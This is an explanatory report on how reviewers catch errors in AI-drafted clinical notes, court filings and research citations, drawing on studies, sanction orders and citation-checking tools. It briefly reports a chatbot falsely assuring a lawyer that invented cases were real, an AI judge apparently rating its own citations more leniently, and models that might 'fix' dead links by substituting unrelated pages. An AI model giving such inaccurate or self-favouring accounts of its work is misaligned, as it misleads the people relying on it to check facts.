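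### Physicians who rated their own drafts

AI scribes are used much more widely than AI extraction for systematic reviews, but the evidence about how well people review the scribes' notes is weaker. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors, scoring the severity of each from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm).

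| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error of severity 4 or 5. In one, the scribe had added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. In another, it had wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error this serious.

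The rated drafts may not have been typical. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters, and each rated drafts from their own clinics. The project team asked each physician for 20 ratings, but most submitted fewer, with a median of 11. A physician who skipped the form on busy days would have left out the notes most likely to get a hurried review.

The physicians also decided what counted as an error, usually a few hours after the visit. The survey covers only the errors they noticed, so a mistake they overlooked when reading the draft would be missing from both the survey and their corrections. Doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study compared notes with transcripts and found about 3.8 omissions per note, while the Davis physicians reported omissions in fewer than one draft in five. Missed errors may not explain the whole gap, because the software was different and Taylor and colleagues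 asked only about information the physician would have included.

*One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes from three AI scribes, cites a vendor's preprint by Bergman and colleagues. In the preprint, clinicians working without help found an error rate of 6.2%, while the vendor's automated reviewer gave a rate of 24.4% for the same notes. If the higher figure is right, the clinicians found at most about a quarter of the errors. However, some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, and the vendor had calibrated the tool.

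The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of the Davis notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Low editing is ambiguous for the reasons given earlier, and also because the percentage of words changed doesn't measure how important the changes are. In a 500-word note, changing "left" to "right" is an edit of 0.2%, while rewriting a paragraph of small talk might be 10%.

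Editing may have little to do with errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no concerns in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data, presumably to adapt them to their own style. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. A sudden change would be worth investigating, but steady shares would not show that anyone had caught the aspirin error.

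The pilot rated drafts, not signed notes. It therefore cannot show how many of the errors were still there after the physician signed.

### Which reviewer removed the errors

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) is an older study that followed errors through to the signed versions of 217 notes, which 144 physicians had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared all three versions with it.

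| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 209 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 129 |
| After the physician's signature | 328 | 21 | 92 |

The error rate fell from 7.4 per 100 words in the first version to 0.3 in the last. Most of this drop came from the transcriptionists, so the overall drop overstates the effect of physician review. The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors they received, and the physicians removed 29% of those that remained. For clinically significant errors, the transcriptionists removed 91% and the physicians removed 49% of the remainder. These percentages are net reductions.

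The physicians' job was harder in one respect, because the transcriptionists had already fixed the easy mistakes. Many of the software's errors were obvious nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5 days". The errors that survived could be much harder to spot. One physician prescribed oxycodone every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The signed note has a well-formed drug, dose and frequency, but it reads as an instruction for the patient to take an opioid around the clock.

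Some of the remaining errors were obvious. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to replace. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A presence check would have caught all 16. Yet physicians had added information to 59 of the notes and deleted information from 37, so many of them had certainly worked on the text before signing.

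Physicians removed 75 of the 128 errors in office notes but only 32 of the 195 in discharge summaries. All the counts are probably too low, because in a test on 33 notes, each of the two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors the other marked.

Zhou and colleagues warned that errors could increase if hospitals handed all the editing to clinicians. At Davis, the AI scribe's drafts went to the physician without a transcriptionist checking them first. Modern AI scribes make far fewer nonsensical errors than the software of 2016, so a transcriptionist would have less to correct, but their remaining errors are more like the missing "PRN" ("as needed").

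### The cost of correcting a draft

Reviewers may also leave an error in place because fixing it takes time. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study of AI replies to patients' messages, estimates how much such drafts differ from what clinicians would write. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the researchers analysed 146,000 conversations and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, which her physician replaced by asking whether she might be pregnant. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially only if physicians have to edit less than 30% of the text.

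The Dartmouth team has not yet measured editing time, but *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports times from real use. Clinicians who kept less than a tenth of the draft spent a median of 100 seconds writing, compared with 74 seconds for those who kept more. Total response times were similar. The extra 26 seconds is small for one message but adds up over a full inbox, whereas sending the draft unchanged takes no editing time.

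### What could explain the better results

In the planted-error experiments, physicians missed two thirds of the errors in AI-drafted messages, and the CSIRO participants who relied on AI explanations missed more than half. The results of the six systematic reviews look much better, but part of the difference may not be real, because nobody knows what share of Claude's errors the verifiers found. Zhou's physicians removed 29% of the errors before signing, so they did about as badly as the physicians in the message experiment. The transcriptionists clearly succeeded, but they differed from the physicians in several ways at once.

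Training is the most obvious difference. Transcriptionists check text for a living, and the verifiers in the six reviews worked in professional review teams. But none of these studies randomly assigned the same material to trained and untrained checkers, so they did not test the effect of training.

The transcriptionists could listen to the recording, and the verifiers had the article. Physicians who sign a dictated note mostly rely on memory, and in Zhou's sample the median time between receiving the text and signing it was almost a day. The CSIRO experiment supports the part of this explanation that it tested, but Barchard and Pace's results for visual checking show that having the source is not enough.

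Time is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the verifiers did not obviously have more of it. The AI-assisted team spent 84 minutes on a typical study with about 148 items, or about 34 seconds per item, apparently including the work on prompts. The CSIRO participants took 25 to 46 seconds per correct judgement. The verifiers may have used their time better. None of these studies varied the time allowed, so its effect is also untested.

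The task may matter most. The verifiers had to check each item on a defined list against the article, whereas a physician who opens a finished note has no such list and can read it from top to bottom without asking whether "as needed" is missing. The double-entry experiments support this explanation, since retyping also makes people deal with every value. It is still unclear whether a list of items to confirm would help a physician with an AI-drafted note, and the verifiers left 5.5% of the items missing even with their lists.

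## Incident records: AI errors in court filings

Lawyers who check AI-drafted court filings have an advantage over physicians who sign dictated notes, because most of the sources they need are published. Opposing lawyers have the same access and a reason to look for mistakes. When someone finds an invented case, the judge may write an order that records who used the AI system, who reviewed the draft and how they reviewed it. These orders describe failed checks in more detail than most studies do, but they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

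### Five things to establish about a citation

Lawyers support the arguments in a brief by citing earlier court decisions. Each citation gives the parties, the court, the year and usually the volume and page where the decision appears, sometimes with a quotation. Before relying on a decision, a lawyer has to confirm that it exists, that the citation details are correct, that any quotation appears in it, that it supports the point it is cited for, and that it is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has overturned it on that point.

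| To establish | What software can settle | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A lookup in a full legal database nearly always settles this | Search elsewhere if nothing comes up, since some decisions are unpublished |
| The details match | The lookup brings up the true details | Compare the names, court, date and page |
| The quotation appears in it | A text search finds the exact words | See whether the words are the court's own or a losing party's argument |
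| It supports the proposition | Nothing conclusive, though an AI tool can offer an opinion | Read the relevant part of the decision |
| It is still good law | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case, flags possible problems | Read the later decisions to see whether they concern the same point |

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the government's lawyer cited *Ohio Valley*, a real federal appeals court decision, for a rule about when an agency's record counts as complete. The citation would have passed a check that the case exists, but the decision does not discuss that rule. The brief also quoted the phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered", neither of which appears in the decision, so a text search would have exposed the false quotations. If the lawyer had paraphrased instead, someone would have had to read the decision to find the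 error.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known incident arose from a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. In March 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief opposing a motion to dismiss the claim. They had used ChatGPT to find cases because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal ones. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings on AI errors in court filings, at least six of the decisions cited in the brief did not exist.

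According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 order, one lawyer for a passenger suing Avianca did the research for a brief, and a colleague signed it because the first lawyer was not admitted to that court. The colleague read the brief for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they could not find most of the decisions cited in the brief. The judge could not find them either and ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies.

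The lawyer who did the research had already searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. The result of this presence check was correct, since the case did not exist. But he assumed that his search didn't cover it, and he got the text of the "opinions" from ChatGPT. The firm then filed that text with the court.

He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked about the others, it said they were also real and could be found in the main legal databases. These answers were worthless as a check because the chatbot he used did not look anything up. It produced a likely reply, just as it had produced the citations. A current chatbot with access to a case database could do a real lookup, but the lawyer would still have to open the decision to know that it had.

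The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they stood by the cases after others questioned them. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven items of misrepresented case law and a false quotation, as well as ten items of the fabricated case law it is known for.

### Four lawyers and no lookup

Three years later, lawyers had much less excuse for not knowing about the problem. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned the lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees. The judge could not find six of the cases cited in three filings. The City had cited four of them and Withers two.

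Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local counsel, a Mississippi lawyer who shared responsibility for the case. Both lead lawyers drafted their filings with an AI tool and verified none of the cases. Withers's local counsel discussed the substance of the drafts with the lead lawyer but did not review the citations. The City's local counsel had not seen the filings. He had let the City's lead lawyer add his signature to earlier papers he had not read, and she did so again. Every filing had two lawyers' signatures, but nobody had checked even that the cited cases existed.

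The opponents did not catch the invented cases either. All four lawyers first learned of them from the judge's order, although Withers's lead lawyer had written a response to a City memorandum that cited one.

The City's lead lawyer worked at a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the research tool's output. She told the judge that the tool was built for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi, and then changed her account. She also argued that the law in her filings was correct even if the cases were not. The judge gave her no credit for this, adopting another court's description of such an outcome as a "stroke of pure luck". Whether a cited case exists is poor evidence of whether the stated rule is correct, because a filing can cite an invented case for a correct rule or a real case for a false one.

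After the judge's order, Withers's local counsel checked every proposition and citation that their side had filed since the case reached Mississippi. The audit found misrepresentations of the law, an invented quotation and another appearance of one of the fake cases. The judge had missed the misrepresentations because the judge's search started from cases that could not be found.

The judge barred the lead lawyers from the court for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. He or she also ordered local counsel to leave the case and pay $1,000 each. In March, after the January hearing, Withers's lead lawyer filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited non-existent cases and statutes, again without verifying the AI output.

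### Checks that someone else was supposed to have done

In other cases, a lawyer believed a check had been done. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.com Inc*, Judge Kearney (2026) considered a motion that a New York firm had drafted under a short deadline. The senior lawyer asked a new law clerk to "double confirm" all the citations and accepted an assurance that this had been done. She did not check them herself, and her Pennsylvania co-counsel signed without reading the cases.

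The judge's staff found eight bad citations, including authorities that did not support the propositions they were cited for, authorities from the wrong jurisdiction and inaccurate quotations. Checking only that each authority exists would have missed many errors of this kind. The opposing lawyers flagged only one false quotation.

When the judge demanded an explanation, the clerk gave the firm a spreadsheet justifying each citation. At least two AI detectors rated the explanations as entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if these were right, the clerk had used AI to back up AI output, much as the lawyer in *Mata* had done. The firm dismissed the clerk, which the judge criticised, and adopted a zero-tolerance policy on AI. Co-counsel made a more useful change by requiring each filing 48 hours before the deadline, together with a copy of every decision it cites, so that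 the citations can be checked against the decisions themselves.

A lawyer can also read a whole brief without checking its citations. In *Lexos v. Overstock* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas considered the conduct of a lawyer who received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full and understood the arguments, but he checked no quotations or citations because none caught his attention. In effect, he checked only whether they looked plausible, and AI-written citations usually do, since their names, courts and page numbers follow the normal pattern. The court found that all five lawyers who had signed violated Rule 11, the federal rule under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law.

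Late delivery was also an issue in a Delaware case. Law360 Pulse's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Judge Kearney likewise spared local counsel a fine, and such leniency may be fair. But a lawyer who receives a brief just before the deadline can still sign it despite having very little time to read the cases it cites.

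### A correction that removed the quotation marks

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. Plaintiffs' counsel filed a correction the next day and admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text without verifying the citations. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

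The corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* removed the quotation marks around the false statements but left the statements in place. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) gives an example in her July order. The brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, but it does not contain this idea.

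The edit made the error harder to find because there was no longer a quotation to search for. The defendants' lawyers nevertheless sent the judge a list of the remaining errors. Plaintiffs' counsel replied that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments, but some of the cases did not support them.

The judge ordered the lawyer to explain what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used, whether any lawyer had verified the cited text, and whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. His answers became public with the final ruling. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (November 2026) that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. He had given the cite check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking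 the citations after their review. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

Lawyers made a similar repair in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that they deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court rejected this as a correction and called it a coverup. Both sets of lawyers had fixed what a simple search could detect.

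### Research tools that cite real cases

Legal research companies sell AI tools that retrieve documents from a case database before they write an answer. Retrieval greatly reduces invented cases, because the tool has real ones to cite, but it does not ensure that the cited case supports the answer.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, and had people with legal training judge the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or was "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support its claim. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, on 43%.

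One answer from Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer could have confirmed that the case existed, that its details matched and that the opinion set out the test without discovering that the answer was wrong. Checking the case in a citator would have immediately shown that it had been overruled.

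The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and the companies have since replaced their models, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to current products. Even then, they were not estimates for everyday use, because the test included deliberately difficult questions, such as ones with a false premise.

More recent court records show that the problem persists, though they cannot establish how often it occurs. The clerk in *Lifetime Well* mainly used Lexis+ AI and another LexisNexis product in late 2025. Vaquill cites *Farris*, an April 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, in which the lawyer had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted provider sponsors the tool.

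AI tools can fail as checkers too. Training slides from the University at Buffalo School of Law describe *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (2024), in which a lawyer used generative AI to write a brief and then tried to check it with a Lexis AI feature. The feature did not flag the two non-existent cases. The tool is old, and a single failure is weak evidence of its general accuracy. But looking up the two citations in an ordinary case database would probably have taken a few minutes, and a lookup is best at catching this kind of error.

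### What the database counts

Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, including 1,492 from the United States. It grew by about five cases a day, although some of the additions may have been older rulings.

People who represented themselves account for 885 of the US cases, and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most entries do not identify the AI tool. Vaquill found a tool named in only 117 of the 587 lawyer cases, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers.

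The database labels errors by kind, including fabricated case law, false quotations and misrepresented case law. One case can have all three labels, as *Mata* does, so the shares of cases with each label can add up to more than 100%. The labels also depend on what the court had reason to discuss. A judge who has found six invented cases can order sanctions without checking whether the real cases in the brief support its arguments.

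Even a perfect split between invented cases and misused real ones would cover only the errors that courts noticed, which are a biased sample. Anyone with access to a legal database can detect an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing. The same search doesn't expose a misused real case, because it returns a case with the right name and a plausible subject. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 briefs, 1,000 cite an invented case and 1,000 misuse a real one. If courts discover 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, the record will contain 600 invented cases and 100 misused ones, although the two errors were equally common.

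The database also cannot give an error rate, because nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings that lawyers checked properly. It includes only cases in which a court addressed the matter in more than a passing reference. If an opponent points out a false citation privately and the lawyer withdraws it, there may be no ruling to record. The sharp rise in recorded cases since 2024 probably comes from a combination of more errors, more AI use and more people looking for errors. Estimating a rate requires sampling documents first and then checking their citations, as researchers have done with scholarly writing.

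### Errors that opponents and judges catch

Unlike most clinical notes and invoices, court filings get a second look from people who did not write them. Avianca's lawyers and the *Leiske* defendants found false citations in time for their next filing. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit sanctioned a lawyer after his opponent, a state agency, identified two non-existent opinions and at least five non-existent quotations in his brief. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that the lawyer never explained how they got there.

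Lawyers sometimes report their own errors. In a Delaware federal case, Judge Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had disclosed AI mistakes, but warned him not to repeat them. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, Barago (2026) treats checking as a job for both sides of a case. She describes an Arizona plaintiff who filed several notices of correction but still faced a sanctions motion because the defendant said the corrections did not cover all the problems.

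Finding an invented case can be quick. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2025) rejected a lawyer's complaint about a short deadline, noting that the judge had found the non-existent citation and ruled in less time than the lawyer had to write the brief.

This is good evidence that opponents and judges catch many invented cases, but weaker evidence that they catch misused ones. In *Lifetime Well*, which was checked more thoroughly, the opponent reported one problem and the judge's staff found eight. In *Withers*, neither side reported any. Lawyers also have the most reason to test citations that hurt their client, and may leave a false but harmless one alone.

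Catching these errors is expensive, and most of the expense falls on people who did not make them. The opposing party has to search for cases that don't exist, which can take longer than finding real ones because an empty search might mean only that the database is incomplete. In the Eleventh Circuit case, the judges ordered the lawyer to pay the agency's fees for its work on the sanctions motion. *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes giving judges broader discretion to compensate parties in this position. According to Vaquill, the median amount is $3,000 among the US lawyer cases for which Charlotin's database records a dollar figure. The largest, in *Couvrette*, is about $110,000. These figures include both fee awards and fines, and fines paid to the court don't reimburse the opposing party.

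AI errors in court filings can also harm the lawyers' clients. In *Withers*, both sides' briefs were tainted, so the judge could not rule on the City's request to decide the case without a trial, and she cancelled the trial planned for March 2026. In June she removed all four lawyers and gave the parties 60 days to find new ones. If Withers neither found a lawyer nor told the court by 7 August that he would represent himself, he would lose his case.

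## Audits of citations in research writing and reports

Audits of research writing can provide error rates, unlike court records, because researchers first choose a set of papers or AI answers and then count both the good and bad citations in it. Most audits check only whether the cited work exists. One audit of AI answers also checked whether the work supported the claim, and nearly all the bad citations it found were to works that exist.

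### Working identifiers, wrong papers

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave AI agents unsolved questions from biomedical research, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. The agents could search ten biomedical databases before answering. Three models produced 4,863 citations, mostly PubMed numbers for papers, with some registry numbers for clinical trials. Jeong ran a presence check to see whether each number led to a real record, then a support check on the records that existed.

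Only about 35 of the 4,863 citations (0.7%) pointed to papers that could not be found. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary database refusals as missing records. Of the 4,649 citations to real papers that were checked for support, 15.9%, or about 739, cited a paper that did not support the claim. The presence check therefore found about 35 of 774 bad citations, or less than 5%.

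In an answer about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91% and cited a PubMed number. That PubMed number belongs to a real study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, so a reader who checked the claim elsewhere would not have found the mistake without opening the cited paper.

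| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged | Wrong paper, first judge | Wrong paper, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Almost all of Qwen3.6's identifiers were real, but by the first judge's count one in five led to the wrong paper. GLM-5.1's citations had by far the worst support, though there were only 97 of them. GLM-5.1 also invented the most identifiers, although Jeong describes its existence rate as near-perfect in a table caption. Jeong tested stronger commercial agents on the same questions but did not audit their citations, so these rates may not apply to those agents.

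The rest of an answer did not help identify a citation to the wrong paper. Answers with such a citation were about as likely as the others to pass a separate test of whether they backed their claims with real evidence. Most of the answers that passed despite a wrong-paper citation also cited at least one paper that supported the claim it was cited for.

### AI judges and one human reader

The support verdicts come from two AI judges, first GLM-5.1 and then Claude Opus 4.7, which read the title and abstract of each cited record. GLM-5.1 was also one of the three models under test. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, but GLM-5.1 was more lenient than Claude on its own citations and stricter on those of the other two models. This may reflect bias in its own favour, although 97 citations are too few to be sure. Claude put the overall wrong-paper rate at 10.6%. The wrong-paper rate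 excludes partial support, which was GLM-5.1's most common verdict, at 46.7%. GLM-5.1 judged that only 37.4% of the real citations fully supported their claims.

An abstract can leave out the finding that a claim relies on, so a judge that reads only abstracts might reject good citations. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result, because a recheck of 149 citations using the full text gave a rate of 16.1%. However, in a small human check, a reader without medical expertise marked fewer citations as wrong than either AI judge did. The reader marked 6 of 50, while the first AI judge had marked 18 and the second 11. The sample deliberately included many doubtful citations.

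Both AI judges had flagged five of the reader's six, including the vaccine citation, so the blatant cases are real. The borderline cases are unsettled because the AI judges may have been too strict, or the reader may have accepted papers that were on the right topic but did not establish the claim. Jeong has left that question to medical experts, and until they answer it, the 10.6% and 15.9% figures are estimates by two AI systems.

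Jeong also had a language model write a reference answer for some of the questions. Almost all the PubMed IDs in these answers existed, but about 74% pointed to papers that did not support the text, and the second judge found nearly the same rate. Jeong therefore did not use the answers as a source of correct citations. A team that checked only whether the references were real would probably have accepted them.

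### Invented references in published papers and reports

The large audits of published work test only whether the cited work exists. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three computational-linguistics conferences held in both 2024 and 2025. The researchers' software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that mentioned the field's own conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and searched for each title in bibliographic databases. It flagged a reference when no title it found was at least 90% similar. The researchers then searched for the flagged references by hand and counted one as invented if they could not find the work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors.

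The researchers confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers). The true numbers are probably higher, because the software checked only some references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The search by hand was essential because the software had flagged references in 2,950 papers, and in 2,655 of them the researchers could not confirm that any were invented.

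*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate, 146,932 invented references in 2025. The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the failure rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess. This method doesn't identify which references were invented, and because the data ended in August 2025, the total assumes that the trend continued to December. In August the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN.

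A second large audit found far fewer fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they had found 4,046 in PubMed Central articles from January 2023 to February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number in the same archive for August 2025 alone. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. The *Lancet* team verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, so it would have missed invented references that had neither. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could include real works that are hard to find, if authors now cite more of those than they used to. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference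 rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Bad references can have causes other than AI. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an untraceable or seriously wrong reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and 1.61% did in 2025. Sixteen papers cited a 2020 paper called AugMix under the same wrong title. The researchers found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, which hosts conference papers, gives this wrong title, and they suggest the error may have started there.

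Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The moderators who screen papers for arXiv let through an estimated 78.8%, though checking references is not their job.

Government reports can also contain fake citations. Zhao and colleagues point to coverage in *Science* of fake citations in a prominent US report on children's health. Trump administration officials played down the errors. If the report was reviewed before publication, the review did not remove them. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in policy documents than in science, because policy documents get less editorial review and there is no index for looking up factual claims.

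### How CiteAudit and CiteTracer work

Some conferences now reject papers over invented references, and researchers have built software to detect such references. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among five AI agents. One splits each reference into title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. Another looks for it among references the system has already verified. Two more search the web and scholarly databases, and the last compares the reference with what they found and classifies it as real or fake. The system labels a reference fake if any field is inconsistent with the record, although the rules allow for differences such as a preprint and its journal version having different years.

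CiteAudit automates a presence check on the cited work and a source check on its bibliographic details. It does not compare the cited work with the claim it is cited for, so an author who had read none of the references would pass if their details were right.

CiteTracer, presented in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026), works at the same level but gives more detailed results. It searches the least resource-intensive sources first, starting with its own memory and any links in the reference, then eight scholarly sources and finally the open web, and stops as soon as it can confirm the reference. Fixed rules compare the fields, and language models handle differences that the rules can't resolve. The result shows which field is wrong, such as the year. A third verdict, "potential", covers cases that a person needs to check, such as an author's nickname or a page number that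 no database records.

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references that conference chairs had identified. It labelled 929 of them (97.1%) as fabricated and the other 28 as "potential". The test could not include fabrications that the chairs had missed.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. When CiteTracer read references from PDF files, it flagged 69 of 1,015 genuine ones (6.8%) as fabricated. If a conference checked 10,000 references and 39 were invented, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, CiteTracer would find about 38 of the 39 at these rates but also flag about 677 genuine ones. Only one flag in 19 would be right. The real share may be higher, because the researchers deliberately varied the formatting of about two thirds of the genuine references in the test. Still, someone would have to check every flagged reference, as Li and colleagues recommend.

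Free tools did worse in a small test. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 good references and missed 15 bad ones.

### What researchers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about their habits. They posted the survey on social media and emailed 300 people from the committees and author lists of leading conferences. They received 94 valid responses, mainly from people in AI and computer security. Some questions applied to only part of the group.

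| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Always look up a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect | 86.7% | 65 of 75 AI users |
| Check every time that a cited paper contains the claim | 57.1% | 48 of 84 |
| Have cited a paper that AI suggested without reading the full text | 17.3% | 13 of 75 AI users |
| Have copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it | 41.5% | 39 of 94 |
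| Skim or ignore the reference list when reviewing a paper | 76.7% | 23 of 30 reviewers |

The 86.7% figure is for a presence check, since the question was about looking up a reference in a service such as Google Scholar. Fewer respondents said they always check whether a reference supports the claim it is cited for, although the two questions went to different groups.

Xu and colleagues suspect that people exaggerated how careful they are, because so many also admitted to copying entries unchecked. That is plausible, but both answers could be true. The copied entries may not have come from an AI tool, and 26 of the 39 said they rarely copied entries unchecked. A researcher could look up every AI suggestion and still have pasted in the wrong AugMix title from another source.

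The 76.7% figure comes from only 30 reviewers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 88%. Reviewers who look at the reference list most often check for missing related work, and far fewer check whether the cited papers exist. Only 2 of the 30 said they frequently click on a DOI to see whether a paper is real.

### If software removes the invented references

Automatic checks can remove most broken links from AI output. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests whether a web link works and, if not, whether the Internet Archive ever saved the page. The models could use it to correct their own citations while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5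 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6%, but the drop is large either way. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already rejected.

Rao and colleagues did not test whether the remaining pages supported the claims. A model can respond to a dead link by finding the right page, substituting any working page on the same topic, or deleting the citation. All three reduce the number of broken links, but only the first gives the claim a proper source. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* made a similar repair by hand when he removed the quotation marks and left the false statements in place.

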